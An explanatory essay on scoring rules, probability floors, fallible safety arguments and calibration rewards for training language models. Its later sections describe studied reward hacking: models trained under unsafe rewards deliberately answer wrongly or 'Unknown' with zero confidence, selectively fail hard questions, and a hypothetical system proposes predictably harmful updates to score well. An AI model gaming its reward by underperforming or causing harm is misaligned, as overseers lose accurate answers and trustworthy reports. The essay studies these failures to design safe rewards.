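Even with perfect labels, the better forecaster can rank lower by chance. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probability of every event with a forecaster who is always wrong by 10 percentage points. If the events have probabilities near 50%, the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning on Brier score over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by an average of 0.002 per match. He concludes that he was probably lucky, because his rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is above 0.02.

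Ranking forecasts of rare events reliably takes far more cases. By MacKay's method, the hospital would need about 40,000 updates, with about four harms among them, to distinguish a report of zero from the true probability as reliably as in his 100-question example. Even then, the report of zero has a 9% chance of a better Brier score than the true probability and a 15% chance of a tie. It gets a better logarithmic score only if no harms occur, which has a chance of about 2%.

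The logarithmic score has a smaller advantage when neither forecast is zero. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 cells, each with a true earthquake probability of 1 in 1,000, and a rival forecast one third as high. They name a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. The correct forecast wins 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the logarithmic score, and nearly all the remaining cases have no winner. When the lower probability is the true one, it wins only about 15% of the time under either rule. They also found that the usual method for calculating these intervals, which assumes a bell curve, was unreliable for Brier scores in their simulations of Italy.

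### Choosing a rule to fit the decision

Jewson limited his argument to people who do not yet know what decisions they will make with a forecast. Those who do know can compare forecasts by the losses their decisions would produce. In the hospital example, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, forecaster B and the forecaster who rounded B's smaller figure to zero lead to the same decisions and losses. If that is the only decision the hospital will make, the infinite difference between their logarithmic scores is irrelevant, and the hospital should use a rule that gives the most weight to thresholds near 1 in 1,000.

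Suppose the hospital must also decide about updates for which a harm would mean a loss of 999,999 units, which lowers the threshold to 1 in a million. Even B's smaller figure, 1 in 99,100, is above that threshold, so the hospital would block all million updates if it used B's reports, at a loss of 999,900. With the rounded reports, it would block only the 9,000 database updates and allow ten harms, at a loss of about 10 million. The two forecasters' total Brier penalties differ by only 0.0001, although the losses differ tenfold. A hospital that faces such decisions needs a rule that puts substantial weight on very low thresholds, such as the logarithmic score or a bounded rule designed for them. The Brier score is adequate if the hospital's decisions depend on whether a risk is closer to 10% or 50%.

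## Floors and ceilings on reported probabilities

In the earlier example, a system with an otherwise perfect record received an infinite logarithmic penalty because a formatting error turned one of its reports into zero. A floor, the lowest probability the system may report, would have prevented this. A ceiling works the same way at the other end of the scale. A floor of 1% on the probability of harm is also a ceiling of 99% on the probability of safety.

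A floor on reported probabilities is practical because it protects a score from one mistake. A better reason for a floor is that a tiny probability usually comes from an argument that may be wrong.

### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the scientists' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader should use is

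P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The scientists gave only P(X | A). Suppose their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. If the scientists call the catastrophe impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but the total is still one in a million.

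Ord and colleagues argue that a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so allowing for a flaw would nearly always raise the overall estimate. They also allow for a flaw in their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure.

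The chance of a serious flaw is hard to measure. One statistical model suggests that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since journals retract papers only for serious, easily noticed errors. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong. Most of those errors came from rounding or copying, so the figure probably overstates how often a conclusion is wrong.

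They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by splitting the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

If each of the three factors is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. The bomb's designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

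Particle colliders test the formula more directly. Physicists calculated that a US collider at Brookhaven had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the calculation had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The possibility of a mistake would then add less than 2 in a billion to the estimated risk only if the chance of disaster given a mistake was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

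The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but people could only observe a world that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. The case is good evidence that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, but it gives no reason to think the risk is high when such an argument is flawed.

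Some estimates are so small that no argument could support them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Even if his argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total probability of disaster would be 10^−24, which is 10^16 times as large as 10^−40.

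Nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the physics were flawed, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on the total risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion, the total risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They consider it unwise to assume such a low figure without a further argument. A critic could reply that only certain theories predict that the collider will produce black holes, and that if physicists have misunderstood those theories, it may not produce any. This dispute is about the risk given a flaw, which the formula cannot determine.

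### Why fallibility sets no universal floor

The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar point about elections in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). Suppose a model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander calls this the internal level of confidence. His own confidence, the external level, would be much lower, because a programming error or a confused modeller is far more likely than one in a billion. If the model were flawed, he would move back towards his starting probability, which is about 50% for an election between two candidates. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is worthless, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 1 in 200.

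Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* explained why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. With a more conservative assumption, the same approach gave about 95%. The website FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%. Clinton lost. One result can't show which figure was right, but changing a single assumption had raised the model's probability of her losing from 1–2% to about 5%.

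Alexander excludes lotteries from this correction. If Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion. This holds even if the lottery might be rigged, because there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Ord and colleagues also mention lotteries, which nobody could run without reliable probabilities below one in a million.

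The table shows how much the overall probability depends on the risk if the argument is flawed. In each row, the argument gives a probability of one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

| Probability if the argument is flawed | Example | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | an upset in a two-candidate election | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | the catastrophe in the scientific report | 1 in 1,000,000 |
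| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Bob winning the lottery | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

If an argument against an event has a 1% chance of being wrong, the event's probability must be at least 1% only if the event is certain to happen whenever the argument fails. People sometimes overlook this condition when they reason that no probability should be below 1% because no argument is more than 99% reliable. Cromwell's rule doesn't support a floor of 1% either, since it excludes only a credence of exactly zero.

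Further arguments can also reduce the total. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, flaws add one in a billion to the total, instead of one in a million with a single argument. Ord and colleagues find this structure in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider by Mangano and Steven Giddings. The physicists argue first that any black holes would quickly decay, and then that any that did not decay could not lose their electric charge. Finally, they argue that if both claims were wrong and black holes could quickly consume the Earth, cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The calculation is correct only if the arguments are independent. For example, two reviews of a server update can easily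 both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty documentation.

The hospital has an advantage over the physicists, because it can check its records for the risk that remains when an argument fails. Suppose an analysis of the code concludes that an update has only a one in a billion chance of damaging patient records, and analyses of this kind are wrong 1% of the time. The hospital might assume that if this one is wrong, the risk is the usual 1 in 10,000. The total is about one in a million, and the update should go ahead even with the stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000. But updates where the analysis fails may not be typical. If it usually fails because someone has hidden malicious code, the risk when it fails might be 1 in 10. The total would be just over 1 in 1,000, and the hospital should block the update under either threshold.

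All of these corrections apply to the credence, so a system that has already allowed for flaws in its reasoning and arrived at a credence of one in a million has no further reason to report 1%.

### Honesty and calibration at the limits

Suppose the developers of the hospital's AI system forbid reports below 1% or above 99% and score its reports with a strictly proper rule. A system with a credence between those limits still does best to report that credence exactly. A system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 does best to report 1%, the nearest permitted value. This is because a proper scoring rule can be treated as a collection of yes/no decisions, each with its own probability threshold. A report leads to the wrong decision at the thresholds between it and the credence, so the expected penalty rises as the report moves further from the credence.

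Calibration fails at the floor, however, because the system reports 1% for every credence from zero to 1%. If it assesses 10,000 updates that each have a 1 in 10,000 risk, its reports imply 100 harmful updates, when the expected number is one. A calibration test would show that it overstates the risk a hundredfold, even though 1% is the permitted report with the best expected score.

Anyone who knows about the floor can read "1%" as "1% or less", so the report need not mislead them. But they can't tell whether the system's credence is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and what they should do may depend on the difference. With the threshold of 1 in 1,000, a hospital that took the reports literally would block all million updates in the earlier example and lose 999,900 units. It would lose only 99,900 by allowing every update, so in this case it would be better off ignoring the system. A useful floor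 must be below the lowest threshold at which anyone will act on the report, and the same is true of any clipping inside a guardrail.

A floor helps when a system is overconfident. Suppose a system reports one in a million and a floor raises this to 1 in 1,000. The change improves the expected Brier score if harm happens in more than about 1 in 2,000 cases, and the expected logarithmic score if it happens in more than about 1 in 6,900. If harm is rarer than about 1 in 6,900, the floor makes both scores worse. To tell whether a floor will help, developers therefore need a rough estimate of how often harm happens when the system reports very low probabilities, and for the rarest harms that estimate requires a very long record.

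### Floors over many outcomes

A floor that seems harmless for one question can make the probabilities incoherent when it is applied to many. If exactly one of 1,000 outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 1, but with a floor of 1% on each, they add up to at least 10. For N mutually exclusive outcomes, a coherent set of reports requires a floor no higher than 1/N.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this on some of its questions. According to its *Scores FAQ*, when a question asks for a quantity with a limited number of possible values, the lowest permitted probability for each value is 0.01 divided by the number of values. The floors therefore always add up to 0.01. With 1,000 values, for example, each floor is 1 in 100,000. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus requires the forecasts to add up to 100%. It also has question groups, which may list several exclusive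 outcomes but treat and score each as a separate question. Metaculus does not make its community's combined forecasts for these outcomes add up to 100%.

A floor can also prevent a system from reporting that two rare events are independent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tests AI systems on questions about the future. Half of the questions in its sets of 1,000 pair two events and ask for the probability of each combination, such as both events happening. Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 1%. The probability that both happen is 1 in 10,000, but the lowest probability a system with a 1% floor can report is 1%, the same as for each event alone. Together, these reports imply that if either event happens, the other is certain to happen too.

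The same floor can also imply very different levels of risk depending on how questions divide up time. A system with a floor of 0.1% can report a 0.1% chance that a server fails at some point this year. If it has to report a separate probability for each day, the lowest it can report is 0.1% per day. If failures on different days are independent, those daily reports imply about a 31% chance of at least one failure in the year.

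### Four ways to keep probabilities away from zero

A limit on reports is one of four devices that developers and forecasting platforms can use. It requires that

ε ≤ q ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the floor. The limit changes the number that a reader sees.

Clipping inside the score leaves the report alone. The forecaster can report any q, but the scorer calculates the penalty as if the report were

clip(q) = ε if q is below ε, 1 − ε if q is above 1 − ε, and q otherwise

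If a scoring rule treats every report below a small floor ε as ε, all reports between zero and ε receive the same penalty. A forecaster whose credence is below ε loses nothing by reporting it honestly, but would do just as well by reporting zero. Readers therefore cannot rely on differences between reports below ε. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses such a floor in a logarithmic reward for language models because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

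Mixing averages the report with a fixed probability b, such as a base rate:

q′ = (1 − λ) × q + λ × b

The weight λ is between zero and one, and the lowest possible result is λ × b. The formula is the same as the one for flawed arguments, with λ as the chance of a flaw and b as the risk if there is one. For continuous quantities, Metaculus similarly adds a uniform distribution with a height of 0.01 to every forecast to prevent extreme logarithmic scores.

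Shrinking multiplies the log-odds by a number k between zero and one:

log-odds of q′ = k × log-odds of q

In terms of probabilities, q′ is q^k / (q^k + (1 − q)^k). *Crystal Ball Cup*, the web page of a 2025 forecasting contest, gives this formula for rescaling a contestant's confidence and notes that each contestant has a value of k that maximizes their score.

The table shows the four devices applied to the same reports. The limit and the clipping use a floor of 1 in 1,000, the mixing gives 1% weight to a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and the shrinking halves the log-odds.

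| Original report | Limit on reports | Clipping inside the score | Mixing | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | reader sees 0, scored as 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | reader sees 1 in 1,000,000, scored as 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 503,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | reader sees 1 in 10,000, scored as 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
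| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 for both | 1 in 101 | 1 in 11 |

Mixing and shrinking keep different reports distinct, whereas a limit gives all reports below ε the same value. But shrinking leaves a report of zero at zero, so it doesn't prevent an infinite logarithmic penalty. It also pulls every report towards 50%, which is a poor choice for rare harms. In the table, shrinking multiplies a correct report of 1 in 10,000 by about a hundred. Adding a constant to the shrunken log-odds pulls reports towards a chosen base rate instead.

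Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, adds a constant to this adjustment and estimates both k and the constant from past outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI forecasters, recommends this kind of adjustment as well as capping. It describes an analysis in which Platt scaling improved the Brier score of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Raising a report from zero to 1% improves the Brier score by only 0.02 even when the event happens, and worsens it slightly when the event does not. The average improvement of 0.016 must therefore have come mostly from less extreme forecasts, so the analysis is weak evidence about very small probabilities.

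Mixing and shrinking can also encourage dishonest reports if the scorer applies them after the forecaster has reported. A forecaster who knows the formula does best to report a more extreme number, so that the adjusted number matches their credence. If the scorer mixes each report with a probability of 50%, giving the 50% a weight of 1%, a forecaster with a credence of 3% should report about 2.5%, and one with a credence below 0.5% should report zero. If the scorer halves the log-odds, a forecaster with a credence of 1 in 10,000 should report about 1 in 100 million. An analyst can avoid this problem by scoring the original reports and using the adjusted ones only to make decisions.

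### Choosing the floor

Under the logarithmic rule, a floor of ε caps the penalty at −ln ε. The table compares three floors. Its last column shows how much each would add to the expected penalty over a million hospital updates with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, for a system that would report that risk correctly without a floor.

| Floor | Largest logarithmic penalty | Extra expected penalty over a million updates |
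|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 9,489 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 670 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0 |

The largest penalty grows slowly as the floor falls. A floor of one in a million is 10,000 times lower than a floor of 1%, but its largest penalty is only three times as high. The lower floor would have limited the penalty for the formatting error to 13.82 points, in a record with a total penalty of about 1,000, without changing any of the correct reports. So there is little reason to choose a floor as high as 1% for a system that assesses many rare harms.

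A high floor is easier to justify in a short contest than in a long one. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* points out that when a few very bad guesses can dominate the scores, it may take many more predictions to measure a forecaster's skill. A high floor reduces that problem. It also hides differences between very small probabilities, but this matters less if few questions concern very rare events.

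### The rules on forecasting platforms

Metaculus accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. It links these limits to its use of the logarithmic scoring rule, which could otherwise produce infinitely negative scores. Its Baseline score gives a forecast of 50% zero points and, within the limits, ranges from −897 to +99.9. One forecast with the worst possible score therefore cancels out about nine with the best.

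Metaculus also warns its forecasters about extreme probabilities within the limits. Under a natural-log scoring rule, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The move improves the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 255.

These limits affect how people should interpret Metaculus's forecasts of unlikely catastrophes, although they do not commit Metaculus to the view that every event has at least a 0.1% chance. Its community forecast is based on a median, so if every forecaster believes an event has a one in a million chance and follows the incentives, the community forecast will be 0.1%. Someone who took that figure literally would overestimate the forecasters' credence a thousandfold.

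Karger and colleagues allow ForecastBench forecasts from zero to one, inclusive. They use the Brier score, which is bounded, so they don't need a floor to prevent infinite penalties. But a floor on another platform can have a small effect. Some ForecastBench questions come from Metaculus and similar sites, and until such a question resolves, the benchmark scores a forecast by its squared distance from the site's latest crowd forecast. If the crowd is at Metaculus's floor of 0.1%, an AI system with a credence of 0.01% gets a better provisional score by reporting 0.1%. The difference in score is less than 0.000001, and it disappears when the question resolves and the benchmark scores the forecast against the outcome.

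The ForecastBench leaderboard now gives results mainly as a Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The index is 100% for perfect foresight and 50% for someone who always forecasts 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute originally described it as strictly proper but withdrew the claim in March 2026. The claim was wrong because, with a single question, the square root of the squared difference is the absolute difference, which is the improper penalty described earlier. The leaderboard takes the root of an average over many questions, which greatly weakens the incentive to exaggerate. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

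*Crystal Ball Cup* uses an unbounded logarithmic score and accepts any probability from zero to one. Even without a floor, contestants can avoid an infinite penalty by never reporting exactly zero or one. Unlike contestants on Metaculus, they can still report one in a million when they believe it.

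## Training language models with scoring-rule rewards

People who enter a forecasting contest can read the scoring rule and work out what to report. With a language model, developers can build the rule into training, by reversing the sign of the penalty and using it as a reward. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The model answers a question and states its confidence, the probability it reports that its own answer is right. Training then repeats two steps:

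1. The model writes several responses to a question, each with an answer and a confidence. A program checks the answers and calculates a reward for each response.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely and responses with lower rewards become less likely.

Developers who train models to reason usually reward correctness alone, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a confident mistake. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess even when it is only 10% sure, and claiming to be certain does not reduce that reward.

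Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of them correctly. The researchers grouped its answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average, the expected calibration error, was 0.37, as was the average Brier penalty. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would also score 0.37 on both measures.

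A reward that ignores a model's confidence neither discourages overconfidence nor favours high confidence. But if the model's reported probabilities are also the chances with which it picks its answers, the reward favours certainty. Suppose a model answers "harm" with probability q and "no harm" otherwise, and earns 1 when it is right. Its expected reward is the same as under the improper payment rule from the weather example, so it maximises that reward by setting q to zero or one. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) therefore expect models that learn from this reward to be overconfident.

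### A logarithmic reward for a fixed answer

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat a stated confidence c as a bet that earns a reward of ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when c equals the chance that the answer is right.

Their model, a version of Llama-3-8B, first writes an answer. The training treats that answer as fixed and changes only the model's confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 10. They rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change which score has the highest expected reward, and gave a reward of −3 to responses in the wrong format.

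The score clips the model's confidence at a small number ε and 1 − ε, so training with this reward cannot teach the model to distinguish between confidences beyond either limit. The whole-number scale has a larger effect, because it has no value between 0 and 10%. With an ε of 0.001, for example, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 10 out of 10 whenever its chance of being wrong is below about 2.2%. It would therefore give the same report for a 1 in 50 risk of error as for a 1 in a million risk.

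Before training, the model had a calibration error of 0.35 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Asking it each question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed reduced the error to 0.11, but required many more answers per question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training with the logarithmic reward substantially improved calibration, and the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

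### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Training on fixed answers doesn't make the answers any better. Damani and colleagues wanted to improve both the answers and the confidence, so they combined two rewards in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is nearly 1 for a confident right answer, nearly −1 for a confident wrong answer, and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

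Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot increase its expected reward by sacrificing accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the answer's chance of being right. The expected correctness is then p and the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

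They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, varying the difficulty by removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense. The table also includes an alternative that requires more computation, in which a second model learns to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers are right.

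| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the base model's calibration error, while training for correctness alone increased it. But the remaining gap still averaged 21 percentage points, which is large enough to call for caution when using a model's stated confidence outside the tasks it trained on. Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR carried over better than the second model, including that the RLCR model writes out reasoning about its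 uncertainty, but they did not test these reasons separately.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant in which the model was first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration on mathematics, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped significantly, possibly because the extra examples made it lose other skills.

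These calibration errors are a poor measure of calibration at extreme probabilities, because Damani and colleagues sorted confidences into ten groups, which puts 91% and 99.99% in the same group.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem that it could replace the Brier penalty in RLCR. But the combined reward can then be higher for a wrong answer. The expected logarithmic penalty for an honest report is the entropy,

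H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

so a model that answers as well as it can and reports honestly expects p − H(p). At a 50% chance of being right, this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

The same model could instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "unknown" to a question that has a definite answer, and report a confidence of zero. It would get no reward for correctness, but also no penalty, because its stated confidence would be accurate. Its total reward would be 0, which is better than −0.19. The expected reward for an honest attempt is above 0 only when p is above about 0.648, so a model that is less than about 65% sure does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

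Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They studied four rewards, including one that doubles the Brier penalty and a hybrid whose formula is given below. The next table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under each.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Hybrid |
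|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

A negative value means that deliberate failure would earn more. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward falls until p, the chance of being right, reaches about 27%, then rises. A model that starts with a 20% chance of being right can therefore increase its reward by getting slightly worse, and can reach total failure in small steps.

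### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues attribute the problem to the logarithmic score being unbounded, and note that a version of their theorem holds for bounded proper rules. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier penalty, which is bounded, also fails if its weight is above 1, and that some unbounded rewards are safe.

They consider any reward f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where both change smoothly with the confidence c. They call for two things at once: an honest confidence must earn at least as much as any other, and a model must not be able to gain by answering worse than it can. A reward meets both demands if and only if two conditions hold:

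1. The rewards are proper. This requires f′(c)/(1 − c) and −g′(c)/c to be equal and never negative, where f′ and g′ are the slopes.
2. As the confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

The shared value in the first condition is the weight w(c) that a scoring rule gives to decisions with threshold c. If this weight is above zero at every threshold, the reward also positively favors honest confidence reports and the best answers the model can give. A reward of 1 for any correct answer, regardless of confidence, meets both conditions, but its weight is zero, so the reported confidence doesn't affect the reward.

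The second condition is enough. For an honest model whose chance of being right is c, the slope of the expected reward is f(c) − g(c). In a proper scheme, f never falls and g never rises as c increases, so if the slope isn't negative at c = 0, it isn't negative anywhere.

Let the reward be 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier penalty. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. At k = 2, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below one half. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe value. The bounded rule midway between the Brier and logarithmic scores has a maximum penalty of 1.57, so it is safe only with a weight of about 0.64 or less. The plain logarithmic penalty is infinite for a right answer at zero confidence, so no positive weight is safe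 over the whole range of confidence.

The hybrid reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This equals 1 minus MacKay's earthquake penalty, with a wrong answer in place of the earthquake. Both rewards are 0 at zero confidence, so the hybrid meets the second condition even though its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. An infinite penalty is therefore safe for wrong answers at full confidence and dangerous only for right answers at zero confidence. The unlimited penalty for confident mistakes also gives the model a strong incentive to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of error from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

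A floor on confidence can also make the logarithmic penalty safe, provided that its weight is small enough. If ε is the lowest confidence a model can state, the weight must be at most

1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This is 0.22 for a floor of 1% and 0.07 for a floor of one in a million. A lower floor lets the model express smaller probabilities, but developers must then give accurate confidence less weight relative to correctness.

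### Reward hacking in experiments

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with these and other rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the hardest questions in two sets of mathematics problems, and on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
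|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
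| Hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With no reward for correctness, the model learned to answer every question wrongly. The two unsafe combinations had the same effect on DeepMath but a more selective one on HotpotQA. When the Brier penalty counted double, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the theory that a model gains reward by failing only where its confidence is low. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Selective hacking is harder to notice than total failure because average accuracy can still rise during training while the model learns to fail the hardest questions.

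The unsafe rewards did much less damage on BigMath, although the model was right on only about a third of the hard questions. Training may not find the strategy of failing even when the reward favors it, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it will. Damani and colleagues had also tried unsafe rewards and found no clear evidence of hacking.

The weight of 0.19 on the logarithmic penalty was just small enough to keep the reward safe at the lowest confidence the model could state, about 0.5%. The safe rewards mostly kept accuracy close to what training for correctness alone achieved. The exception was the hybrid on DeepMath, which reached 29.2%, compared with 41.9% for correctness alone. The theory describes which behaviour earns the most reward, but a training run can still fail to reach that behaviour.

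Models trained with different safe rewards also differed in the direction of their remaining errors. Some of these rewards penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models generally became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence grew. Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attributed to its many incorrectly formatted responses.

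### Rewards for declining to answer

Developers sometimes want a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues build on a scheme by Adam Kalai and others, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model maximizes its expected reward by answering when its chance of being right is above t and declining when it is below t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs to be right three times out of four to break even. Averaging this scheme over many thresholds gives a safe reward for stated confidence, and Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g.

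Tan and colleagues also propose an alternative that makes use of reward hacking. Developers take a safe reward and subtract f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. The paper presents t as the confidence below which declining is better, but the actual threshold is higher. With the RLCR reward, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes (p − t)², while declining with zero confidence earns t², so answering is better only if p is above 2t. If t is 0.3, a model that is 50% sure earns 0.04 by answering and 0.09 by declining, so it will decline until it is 60% sure. A developer who wants a threshold of 30% would set t to 0.15.

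### Fixed questions about harm

Confidence reward hacking is possible because the rule scores the claim "my answer is right", which the model can make false by changing its answer. The model has no such control if the question is "will this update cause serious harm?" and someone else proposed the update. A system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 then gets the highest expected reward by reporting 1 in 10,000, as long as the reward depends on the outcome and not on whether anyone approves of the report. Developers can use the logarithmic score at full strength, with no separate reward for correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues could also use it safely because they fixed the answer before they trained the confidence.

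The loophole returns if one system both proposes updates and is rewarded only for predicting their effects. The system can earn a perfect score by proposing an update that is certain to corrupt records or one that is certain to be harmless, while an update with a 1% risk of corrupting them has a worse expected score than either. Such a system needs a separate reward for proposing safe updates, large enough to outweigh what it could gain from predictable harm.

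### Rewarding correctness minus the stated probability

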